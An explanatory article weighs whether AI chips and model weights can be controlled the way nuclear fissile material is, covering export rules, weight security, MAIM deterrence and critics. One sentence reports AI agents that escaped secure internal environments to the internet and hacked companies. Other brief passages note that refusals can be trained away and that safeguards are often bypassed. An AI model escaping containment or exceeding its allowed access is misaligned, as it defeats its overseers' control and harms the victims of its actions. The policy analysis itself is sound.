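# Treating AI as a proliferation problem: keeping chips and model weights from rogue states and terrorists

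## What is nonproliferation, and what would it mean for AI?

Nonproliferation is policy that keeps a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors, mainly by controlling the inputs needed to build it. The word comes from nuclear policy, where governments have guarded enriched uranium and plutonium for decades. Some strategists now want governments to guard two inputs of advanced artificial intelligence in the same way, namely the specialised processors used to train and run large models and the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a finished model. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang gave the best-known version of the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). US export law already includes parts of it, although officials wrote the rules on AI processors mostly with China in mind.

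### The nuclear regime

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. This material is harder to obtain than the rest of a simple bomb. Physicists have understood the basic designs since 1945, and any industrial state can make the explosives and electronics. But only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium typically contains about 90 per cent. To reach that level, a state usually runs thousands of centrifuges for months or years. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a state has to breed it in a reactor and then separate it from intensely radioactive spent fuel. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, spent more than 80 per cent of its money on the sites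 that produced the material and about 4 per cent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons.

This makes fissile material the bottleneck. The plants that produce it are large, costly and few, and a government or group cannot build a bomb without the material, however skilled it is. But a bomb takes only a small amount. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, could be enough.

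Three arrangements between states protect the bottleneck. The first is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a bargain in force since 1970. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) kept their arsenals, but promised not to help others acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members renounced nuclear weapons and kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

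The IAEA checks that members without nuclear weapons keep their commitments. Each declares its nuclear material, and inspectors audit the accounts, seal containers, install cameras and take samples so that they would notice in time if enough for a bomb went missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The agency then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it. Inspectors can report a state that cheats but cannot stop it, and the agency's board can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

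The Nuclear Suppliers Group sets common guidelines for nuclear exports. The main exporting countries formed it in response to India's first nuclear test, in 1974, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. They later extended the guidelines to dual-use goods, such as certain machine tools, which have both civilian and weapons uses. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each member applies them through its own export controls.

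Terrorist groups and smugglers don't sign treaties or admit inspectors. In early 2004 the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to having sold nuclear technology abroad through a network of private middlemen, whose customers included Libya, Iran and North Korea. On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)*. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, says the Council intended it to fill the gap that existing law had left around non-state actors. A treaty binds only the states that join it. The Council avoided that limit by declaring proliferation a threat to international peace, which allowed it to make binding rules under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, according to a briefing paper from the London institute Chatham House.

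The resolution requires every state to refuse support to non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to outlaw their attempts and the financing of those attempts. Every state must also account for sensitive materials, protect them physically, police its borders, and run export controls that cover transit, re-export and the final user. The Security Council defined a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which covers brokers such as Khan's middlemen as well as terrorists. Because nobody can inspect a terrorist cell, the Council made each government answerable for what happens on its own territory, and invited richer states to help those without the means. The resolution predates modern AI and does not mention it. However, its definition of "related materials" includes technology on national control lists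 that could be used to design such weapons, and a lawyer might argue that some AI models fit that wording.

### Chips, training and weights

An AI chip is a processor made for training and running large AI models. It performs many multiplications and additions at the same time, and these operations make up almost all of a large model's computation. Developers link thousands of these chips in data centres. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform up to about a thousand trillion such operations per second. Analysts often express a stock of mixed chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

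A language model is in effect a very long formula, and its weights are the numbers in that formula. The weights start out random. During training, software gives the model some text, has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Running a model means using the finished weights to produce answers, without changing them.

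The two activities differ greatly in cost. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token of training text, while running takes about two per weight for every token the model reads or writes. Take a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

- Training takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate in practice, one chip would need about 500 years and 16,000 chips about eleven days.
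- Running takes 2 × 70 billion, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, which is less than a thousandth of a second of one chip's arithmetic.

At two bytes per weight, the finished model is a 140-gigabyte file. It fits on a cheap external drive, and a single server can run it. The largest models need more hardware. A company that serves millions of users, or a government that wants thousands of copies working at once, needs a large number of chips just to run the model.

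Who holds the file therefore matters. Most leading developers keep their best models' weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests, which means the developers can refuse or record requests, close accounts and correct faults. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these controls and can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Anyone can run an open-weight model unobserved and train it further, and a modest amount of training can stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Someone who steals unpublished weights can do the same.

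Controls on chips and controls on weights therefore serve different purposes. A shortage of chips limits who can train a model and how much they can use one, but someone who has the weights can skip the training.

### Licences and country lists

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls on civilian and dual-use goods, including AI chips. The State Department separately controls weapons. To learn whether a shipment needs a licence, an exporter looks up why BIS controls the product and then consults BIS's chart, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 738*. The chart lists countries down the side and reasons for control, such as nuclear nonproliferation, missile technology and regional stability, across the top. An X where the two meet means the exporter must apply for a licence. Further rules depend on who the buyer is and what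 the buyer intends to do.

The review policy determines how officials treat a licence application. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason against it. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant makes an unusually good case. Case-by-case review falls between the two, and a policy of denial is stricter than all three. In May 2026, the State Department ended its policy of denial for arms exports to Ethiopia and began to consider applications individually, as the trade lawyers Goren and O'Casey (2026) describe in *From Denial to Due Diligence*. The review policy also affects how many firms apply. In its *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security expected its more permissive policy towards the country to add about 100 applications a year.

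Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) power over exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, a power the bureau cited again in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). A buyer in one country who resells a controlled chip to a customer in another may therefore need an American licence. BIS also claims authority over some goods that foreign factories make with American technology, which matters because Nvidia's most advanced chips are made largely in Taiwan.

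Many of the strictest provisions apply to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations*, by the lawyers Duffy, Slack and Schroll, lists the consequences of being in the group: restrictions on advanced computing and chipmaking, fewer exemptions from licensing, and rules on advanced chips that cover companies headquartered in a D:5 country even where they operate elsewhere. Those chip rules cover a Chinese firm's data centre in Malaysia, for example. In its diffusion rule of January 2025, BIS sorted countries into three groups for AI exports and built the most restricted group around the D:5 list.

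BIS does not choose the members. It copies them from the State Department's arms regulations, and under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, which contains the table of country groups, the State Department's list prevails wherever the two differ. The State Department has removed three countries in about a year: Cambodia in November 2025, Ethiopia in September 2026, as allAfrica reported in *USA Delists Ethiopia From Arms Embargo, Reversing 2021 Tigray War Time Ban* (2026), and Syria on 1 October 2026. That leaves 21 members of Group D:5:

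- Belarus, Burma (Myanmar), China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela, which face a general policy of denial for arms. Hürriyet Daily News' *US removes Syria from arms export ban* gives these seven as the only countries left, but they make up just one of the State Department's two tables.
- Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Nicaragua, Russia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Zimbabwe, for which the department has written country-specific terms. They appear in the second table, which it last printed in full in the Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025).

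Cyprus is also in the second table, but the State Department has suspended its restrictions on Cyprus through September 2026, and BIS does not include the country in D:5.

Nobody drew up this list with AI in mind. The grounds for an arms embargo in the regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, include the laws on religious freedom and child soldiers. The list includes Haiti but not Pakistan, which built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was home to Khan's network. Countries can also be removed for diplomatic reasons. The Department of State justified removing Cambodia partly by citing its renewed defence cooperation with the United States.

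### Three targets

Debates about AI nonproliferation often lump together three targets that differ in almost every way that matters for policy. China has its own, less advanced chip industry, and Chinese companies train capable models. Export controls might slow its progress or limit its scale, but they cannot leave it without advanced AI. In the nuclear regime, China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and, as a note to the Bureau of Industry and Security's country tables confirms, a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whereas in the AI chip trade it is the main country the supplier wants to restrain.

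Smaller embargoed states such as North Korea and Iran cannot make advanced chips. They have to import them, rent computing power abroad or run models that others have trained, so denying them chips could in principle keep their stocks very low. Russia is a major nuclear power and does not fit the term "rogue state" well, but it also depends on foreign factories for advanced chips.

Politicians and strategists often call some of these governments "rogue states", meaning that they see them as defying international rules. The phrase is a political label with no legal definition. The Clinton administration replaced it with "states of concern" in 2000, and the next administration brought it back. US law does have a list of State Sponsors of Terrorism, which carries legal consequences. The State Department first issued it in 1979, according to the Bourse & Bazaar Foundation's *U.S. Removes Last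 Major Legal Barrier to Syria's Economic Reintegration* (2026). This list also changes with events. Syria was on it from the beginning until 24 August 2026, the date given in *Sanctions and Export Controls Relief for Syria* (2026) by OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office.

A list of countries can't include non-state actors, which here are chiefly terrorist groups, criminal groups and lone attackers. The US government uses lists of names instead. The Treasury embargoes designated terrorists and terrorist organisations, and BIS restricts exports to them. This can hinder a known organisation that buys under its own name, but it does little about a lone attacker whom no agency has identified, who may live in a country where anyone can buy a powerful graphics card or download an open-weight model.

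A policy that works against one of these three targets could therefore make no difference to another. Keeping 100,000 chips out of a Chinese data centre does not hinder an extremist with a downloaded model, and a ban on publishing weights would not stop a state that can train its own models.

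## What do advocates of AI nonproliferation propose?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the fullest case for AI nonproliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared. They define superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #49*). They want governments to deter rival great powers from seizing a decisive lead in AI, to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states, and to use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

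### Intent and capability

Deterrence works on an opponent's intent. A government that could attack holds back because it expects retaliation. For the threat to work, the opponent has to weigh consequences, have something to lose and expect the attack to be traced to it. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leaders of great powers meet these conditions well enough, but they regard terrorists as less predictable. A group that holds no territory and welcomes martyrdom gives a government little to threaten, and investigators may never find out who released a virus. If governments can't rely on deterring such groups, they have to limit what the groups can do. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post summarizing the paper, likewise describes deterrence as a constraint on the intent of superpowers and nonproliferation as a limit on the capabilities of terrorists.

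These advocates worry most about AI systems skilled in virology or hacking. A system with an expert virologist's knowledge could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, and an AI hacker could attack power grids and water systems whose operators are slow to install security updates. In both fields, they expect attackers to have the advantage over defenders, so they would rather keep such systems out of attackers' hands than rely on repairing the damage.

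This reasoning is strongest for terrorists who want to kill as many people as possible. It is weaker for embargoed states such as North Korea, which has a territory, an army and a leadership that wants to survive. The threat of retaliation has helped to prevent another full-scale war on the peninsula since 1953. The better reasons for denying North Korea chips are that its hackers steal money without provoking a military response and that it might sell tools or weights to others. Criminal groups also respond to threats, at least where the police are willing to arrest them. The phrase "rogue actors" covers all of these, although governments can partly deter some of them.

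Limits on chips or model weights also burden every buyer and user, most of whom mean no harm, whereas threats of retaliation burden only those who might attack.

### Compute security

The authors model each of their three levers on existing controls over weapons of mass destruction. For compute security the model is the control of fissile material and of the chemicals that go into chemical weapons. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium", which in practice means knowing where the chips are and stopping smugglers from moving them. American law already requires licences for many chip exports. The authors would extend that system to follow a chip through its whole life:

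- The exporter's licence application names each recipient, so that officials approve a particular end user and not just a country or a distributor.
- An owner who wants to resell the chips has to notify the authorities, and the new owner takes on the same duties.
- Inspectors visit data centres and compare the chips they find with the records.
- When an owner retires chips, officials verify that they no longer work, so that nobody can report them as scrap and sell them on.

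Suppose a company in Malaysia buys 1,000 servers with eight chips each. If the exporter checks the buyer only before shipment, the company could later sell 200 of the servers to a broker, who could sell them to a front company for North Korea without the exporter's knowledge. Under the proposed system, the company would break the law if it didn't report the first sale, and an inspector who counted 800 servers would know that 1,600 chips were missing. The proposal also includes technical aids, such as chips that report their location and firmware that locks a chip moved without permission.

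The usefulness of such an inventory depends on how many chips a user needs. If inspectors lost track of 1 per cent of a stock of a million H100s, the missing 10,000 could train a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens in about eighteen days. Inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing a loss of that size, especially if the chips came from one place. But someone who only wants to run such a model needs just one server with eight chips, and inspectors would be unlikely to notice eight missing chips. Compute security is therefore much better suited to stopping a state from building a large data centre than to stopping a terrorist cell from using AI.

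### What the compute correlation shows

To justify the emphasis on chips, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to develop models and their performance on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. At 100 per cent, scores plotted against compute would fall on a straight line, so a model's compute would predict its score exactly. Researchers usually plot compute on a logarithmic scale for such comparisons, so that each tenfold increase counts as an equal step.

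Developers' skill can still matter when the correlation is this high. Suppose that the models in a sample range evenly from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations of training, and that scores rise by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. The variance of the logarithm of compute is then 4²/12, or about 1.33. With a correlation of 0.95, the remaining scatter has a variance of 1.33 × (1/0.95² − 1), or about 0.14. Its standard deviation is therefore 0.38 on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of about 2.4 in compute. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, about one developer in six would do at least as well as a typical rival with 2.4 times as much compute. The correlation is high mainly because training compute varies ten-thousandfold across the sample.

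The figure is still good evidence in the case of states. A government with a hundredth of the leaders' chips will struggle to train an equally capable model, however good its engineers are. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same score with less compute, so a government can't infer from a correlation measured in one year how many chips a dangerous skill will require a few years later.

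The correlation is much less useful to governments for assessing small groups, because it concerns the compute used to train a model. A terrorist cell would download or steal a large model, or open an account with a company that runs one, rather than train its own. Training the example model with 70 billion weights takes about 45 trillion times as many operations as producing one token of an answer. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, about as long as a novel, takes one H100 about 35 seconds of arithmetic.

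Advocates have a partial reply. Newer models do better on hard problems when they spend more compute on each answer, and a user with many chips can run thousands of copies at once. This matters more for a hacker, who may want to probe many systems simultaneously, than for a person who needs help with a laboratory procedure and can wait an hour for a reply. Stopping terrorists therefore depends mostly on the other two levers.

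### Information security

Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without having to train it. Advocates of nonproliferation therefore want developers to protect weights the way governments and companies protect other sensitive information. They want developers to pay particular attention to terrorists and to insiders, meaning employees who might steal a model for money or out of conviction.

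*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the think tank RAND, defines five levels of security by the attacker each should withstand. Advocates of nonproliferation aim for roughly the third level, which covers criminal syndicates and insiders. They do not ask developers to keep out a superpower's intelligence services, which is much harder. The fifth level covers the most capable states' highest-priority operations. One reason for the lower aim is that an American developer would probably have to require security clearances to resist a superpower, and many foreign researchers could not get them. Many of the field's best researchers come from China, and the companies would lose them, perhaps to Chinese competitors. The advocates' plan for deterrence also depends on rival powers being able to see into each other's AI projects, which perfect secrecy would prevent.

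Protecting weights from theft is pointless if the developer publishes them. Hendrycks and colleagues accept open-weight models in general, but propose banning the release of weights for any model with an expert virologist's skill, because developers cannot take a release back. Schmidt could therefore support the ban without opposing all open models. Fortune (2025) noted that in January 2025 he had called for American investment in open-source AI to compete with the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also looks for a middle way between unrestricted release and prohibition.

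A ban of this kind needs a test to determine what it covers. In April 2025, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the biosecurity group SecureBio, including Hendrycks, published a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took the test. Later that year, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds for virology, anyone could download a model as good as o3 by about April 2026. A government that set the threshold at o3's score would now be banning a capability already in circulation. Advocates could reasonably set a higher threshold, because a written test does not measure whether a model can guide a beginner through a real experiment.

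### AI security

A terrorist can also open an account with an AI company and ask for help. Some advocates propose screening like that done by firms that make DNA to order, which refuse orders that match known pathogens. AI companies would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter questions and answers, and verify who their customers are before giving them access to the riskiest skills. A vaccine researcher at a known institute could then get help that the company withholds from an anonymous user.

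Refusals and filters are not enough without the customer checks. According to the same update of the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time if they have ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7 per cent, and an attacker with thirty attempts would succeed almost nine times out of ten. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures, but the calculation shows why a company gains a lot by closing an account after a few suspicious requests and making it hard for the same person to open another.

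Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to test advanced models for skills useful in building weapons. Companies can hardly do all of this testing themselves, because some of the dangerous details are classified and known only to officials. A commentary in Time argues that a model that passes a test on pandemics still needs separate tests for chemical weapons and explosives, because making and using a nerve agent such as sarin involves entirely different technical steps. Governments have begun to set up such testing, but with little openness. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but would not release it publicly.

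Liability is meant to give companies a financial reason to do all this. A company that expects to pay for harm its model helps cause will spend more on preventing it. The incentive is weaker for the worst harms, because a pandemic could cost far more than any AI company is worth, and a bankrupt company would pay only part of the damages. Advocates mainly worried about catastrophes therefore need testing and safety requirements as well as liability.

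### The link with deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on a different mechanism, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), to restrain great powers. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain control over others through superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues think large AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the great powers are already in this position.

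The nonproliferation plan depends on MAIM in several ways. It leaves China out of its main targets only because deterrence is supposed to restrain China. Its advocates can accept information security that lets superpower spies through because they expect those spies to make deterrence work. The plan also requires the great powers to cooperate, since one large exporter of chips or publisher of weights could supply everyone the others refuse. Advocates think all states have an interest in denying terrorists these tools, but a government that believes it is losing a race for superintelligence will be less willing to burden its own companies for the common good.

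If MAIM fails, some of these choices look worse. A rival that has stolen a leading model's weights could use them to speed up its own programme, and every additional holder is another possible source of leaks to smaller groups. Developers could respond with much stronger security, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals would have only the threat of ballistic attacks left, a dangerously unstable situation. The paper also doubts that deterrence could halt AI progress for good, although deterrence might slow the most advanced projects for a while.

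Nuclear deterrence also had an advantage that MAIM lacks. A government can usually detect a missile launch against it, and it threatens to retaliate afterwards. Under MAIM, it has to strike before the rival succeeds, based on intelligence about software, and it may not know how close the rival is. Several critics doubt that the threat would work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists some of their replies, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive attack.

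Compute security could still work if MAIM failed, since North Korea would still need to import its chips. Screening by AI companies could also still work. The lower standard for protecting weights is harder to defend without MAIM, and a reader who rejects MAIM has good reason to want better security than "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes.

### Statements in 2026

Schmidt has become more pessimistic about chip controls. *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports on a talk he gave in Washington, a video of which spread on Chinese social media in June 2026. He said that he and others in government had worked hard to limit the flow of AI chips to China, and that the policy had seemed to work but was starting to fail. In his account, Chinese engineers had built leading models on weaker hardware, including Huawei's Ascend chips, by using software to get around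 its limits. A year earlier he had believed China was one to two years behind, but he now put the gap at less than six months. He also disliked China's promotion of open models, because no one, including the United States, controls them.

The nonproliferation plan does not mainly target China, but Chinese AI also affects the threat from small groups. When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, a terrorist benefits from Chinese chips without buying any. An American ban on releasing virologist-level models would not bind that company. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, and wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority so that users around the world do not default to Chinese ones. That might help businesses that want a reliable product, but it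 does little about attackers, who can choose the least restricted model available.

Wang left Scale AI for Meta in 2025 to lead its work on superintelligence. In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranks it as the strongest American open model by a wide margin. Leaving out that model and another new American release, Lambert counted more than twenty Chinese open models ahead of the best Western one. Meta claims that a more powerful model, Muse Wonder, matches ChatGPT and Claude. When Constantin (2026) reported on it in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights. Under the ban that Wang and his co-authors proposed, Meta could publish them only if Muse Wonder fell short of an expert virologist's abilities.

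Hendrycks has turned more attention to AI developers. In August 2026, he and his colleagues at the Center for AI Safety wrote about AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. In September, *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) argued that utilitarians working at AI companies might risk human extinction to bring about the universe full of blissful AI systems that they imagine. The 2025 paper had already raised concerns about insiders, but securing model weights does not protect against people authorised to decide how a company builds its models.

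Schmidt's talk and these articles leave the three levers in place, but other advocates want to change the scope of the controls. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would forbid its members from building superintelligence. It would also deny AI chips and the means of making them to every state that did not join, whatever its record on terrorism or arms. Khawam (2026) argues more narrowly, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, that export controls can reduce the risk from published weights only at the right chokepoints.

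## How far are chips and model weights like fissile material?

Fissile material is controllable partly because few plants produce it and nobody can copy it. The most advanced AI chips also come from very few factories, and nobody can copy them without such a factory, but a given task needs fewer chips every year. Model weights are a computer file that anyone who has them can copy, so almost nothing that makes uranium controllable applies to them.

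| | Fissile material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Plants in about a dozen countries | One dominant manufacturer of the most advanced chips | Dozens of companies |
| Physical tracing | Accounts, seals, radiation | Accounts, and power use at large sites | None after release or theft |
| Copying | Impossible | Impossible without a chip factory | Free and exact |
| Civil and military use | Enrichment level separates them in part | No difference | No difference |
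| Amount needed | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 10,000 to 100,000 to train a leading model, a few to run it | One copy |
| Change over time | Hardly any | Falls severalfold a year | Still one copy, on ever cheaper hardware |

### Chips

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells, and Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips. No stage of the nuclear fuel cycle depends so heavily on single companies. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that the high-speed memory in AI chips also comes from a handful of suppliers. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. He does not expect anyone to soon make such chips without giant factories, because new ways of manufacturing semiconductors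 have taken decades to mature.

Single chips are harder to trace than plutonium. A port can screen containers for radiation, but a smuggled chip emits none and fits in hand luggage. Large concentrations of chips are easier to find than single ones. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and the biggest sites draw nearly a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power.

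A diverted chip can train one model after another, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium. But chips fall behind newer ones within a few years, while plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years. If suppliers cut North Korea off from new chips, its existing stock loses value compared with everyone else's. A ban on uranium sales doesn't devalue the bombs a state has already built.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, emphasise the line between civil and military uses of nuclear technology. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, so a supplier can sell it fuel on the condition that it does neither. They find no such line in AI, since the same system that helps a chemist find new drugs could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The nuclear line is less sharp than they suggest. France separates plutonium for civilian fuel,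 and a plant that has enriched uranium to 4 per cent has done most of the enrichment work needed to reach 90 per cent. Still, an inspector who measures 90 per cent knows that the uranium is not meant for an ordinary power station, but could learn nothing comparable about a chip's purpose by examining it.

### Weights

Stealing plutonium leaves a shortfall in the accounts, whereas weights can be copied without removing the original. Barnett argues that a government may be unable to convince its rivals that it has deleted every copy of a dangerous model, even when it has. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models built by companies in 2023 and only two built by governments, so an inspectorate would also have to monitor an industry rather than a few state programmes.

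The large size of model weights gives developers of closed models one modest advantage against theft. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte. If a developer limits outgoing traffic from the servers holding such a file to one megabit per second, a thief would need about three months to copy it over the network. The limit helps only while the file stays on a few well-guarded servers and nobody has published a model of similar ability.

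Once a model's weights are published, inspectors have nothing to inspect. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, drew this lesson from the Chinese model DeepSeek, which people can run on their own hardware, where nobody can detect misuse or check what the model is for. They conclude that safeguards modeled on nuclear ones are no longer sufficient. They would treat the danger as economists treat pollution, by taxing developers according to how much their models could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Such a tax might discourage some releases, but a developer in a country that does not collect it could still supply the whole world.

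### The case against the nuclear framework

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two scholars of military technology, reject the nuclear comparison as a basis for policy. They argue that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and the technology's most important strategic use is the bomb, while AI has uses across the economy, most of them commercial. A rule strict enough to keep AI from terrorists would also restrict hospitals and banks. Horowitz and Kahn accept that AI might teach unskilled people to make terrible weapons, but they consider this uncertain. They add that having more physics PhDs also makes it easier for a country to acquire such weapons, but governments do not regulate degrees as they regulate arms.

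Denying a state fissile material is enough to keep it from building a nuclear bomb, but AI is neither necessary nor sufficient for most of the attacks that advocates of AI nonproliferation fear. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo made sarin without AI and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and a terrorist with an excellent model still needs chemicals, equipment and some practice.

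Horowitz and Kahn next consider what economists call excludability, the extent to which a supplier can keep others from getting a good. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but the two doubt that chips are close enough. Smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips to China on a large scale. Chinese firms have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, better algorithms reduce the need for chips, and open models slightly behind the leading ones may be good enough for most military and criminal purposes.

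They also argue that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes how other states treat it, whereas AI becomes more valuable by degrees as its performance improves, like aircraft or engines. For these reasons they prefer to build on bodies that set standards for widely available products, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Those bodies work mainly with companies that want to sell medicines or fly passengers legally. Similar standards could make ordinary AI products safer but would do little to restrain someone who had downloaded a model to plan an attack.

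Barnett's account of the supply chain is the best reply to the argument about excludability. Horowitz and Kahn contrast AI with a technology that depends on scarce minerals, but uranium ore is fairly common and many countries can buy it, while enrichment plants are scarce. Chips resemble enriched uranium in this respect, because silicon is abundant but few factories can turn it into advanced chips. Barnett therefore thinks governments could still count new chips as they leave the factory, which he considers much easier than finding those already sold.

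Ordinary computers are also a poor substitute for AI chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that small chips linked together waste much of their computing power because they have limited memory and slow connections. The largest successful training run spread over separate sites had reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used AI chips. By one estimate in the article, training a single leading model on household devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world.

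If the value of AI rises with the number and quality of chips, a leaky control that leaves Iran with a tenth of the chips it wants has still achieved something. Nuclear nonproliferation, by contrast, has failed in a state once it tests its first bomb. The reasoning about chips does not apply to a terrorist who needs help with one dangerous procedure, because a single model that is good enough will do.

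The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Horowitz and Kahn grant that export controls can give a country a period of advantage, but they object to the hope of locking a technology down completely. Barnett says the opportunity to restrain AI is closing. They leave open how long chips will remain a bottleneck for a particular danger, which depends on whether the danger comes only from the newest models.

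### Frontier and fixed-capability targets

Helen Toner bases her argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* on this question. She accepts most of what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say about the terrorist threat, but rejects their conclusion that the only answer is to deny terrorists access indefinitely.

Toner distinguishes between policies with a frontier target, which are aimed at whichever systems are the most advanced at the time, and policies with a fixed-capability target, which are aimed at a set level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox. Competing at the frontier keeps getting more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so fewer and fewer organisations can compete, and their data centres become harder to hide. But once someone has reached a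 given level of ability, the cost of reaching it again drops quickly. Terrorist misuse is a fixed-capability problem because a model that can guide an amateur through making a virus stays just as dangerous after better models appear, and more people can afford one each year.

To illustrate this, Toner imagines that each year a small nuclear weapon could be made with less uranium, enriched to a lower level. At first governments could watch large stocks and advanced enrichment plants, much as they do now. Later they would have to watch smaller workshops, and eventually anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The nonproliferation regime would become both more intrusive and less effective.

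If the amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb started at the IAEA's 25 kilograms and fell threefold a year, it would be about 100 grams after five years and about 0.4 grams after ten. A cubic metre of typical soil contains around 4.5 grams of uranium, of which 0.03 grams is uranium-235, so after ten years the top metre of soil in a garden four metres square would contain enough for a bomb. In reality, the physics of the chain reaction sets a minimum. Designers have learned to use somewhat less material than in 1945, but the IAEA has used the same thresholds for decades.

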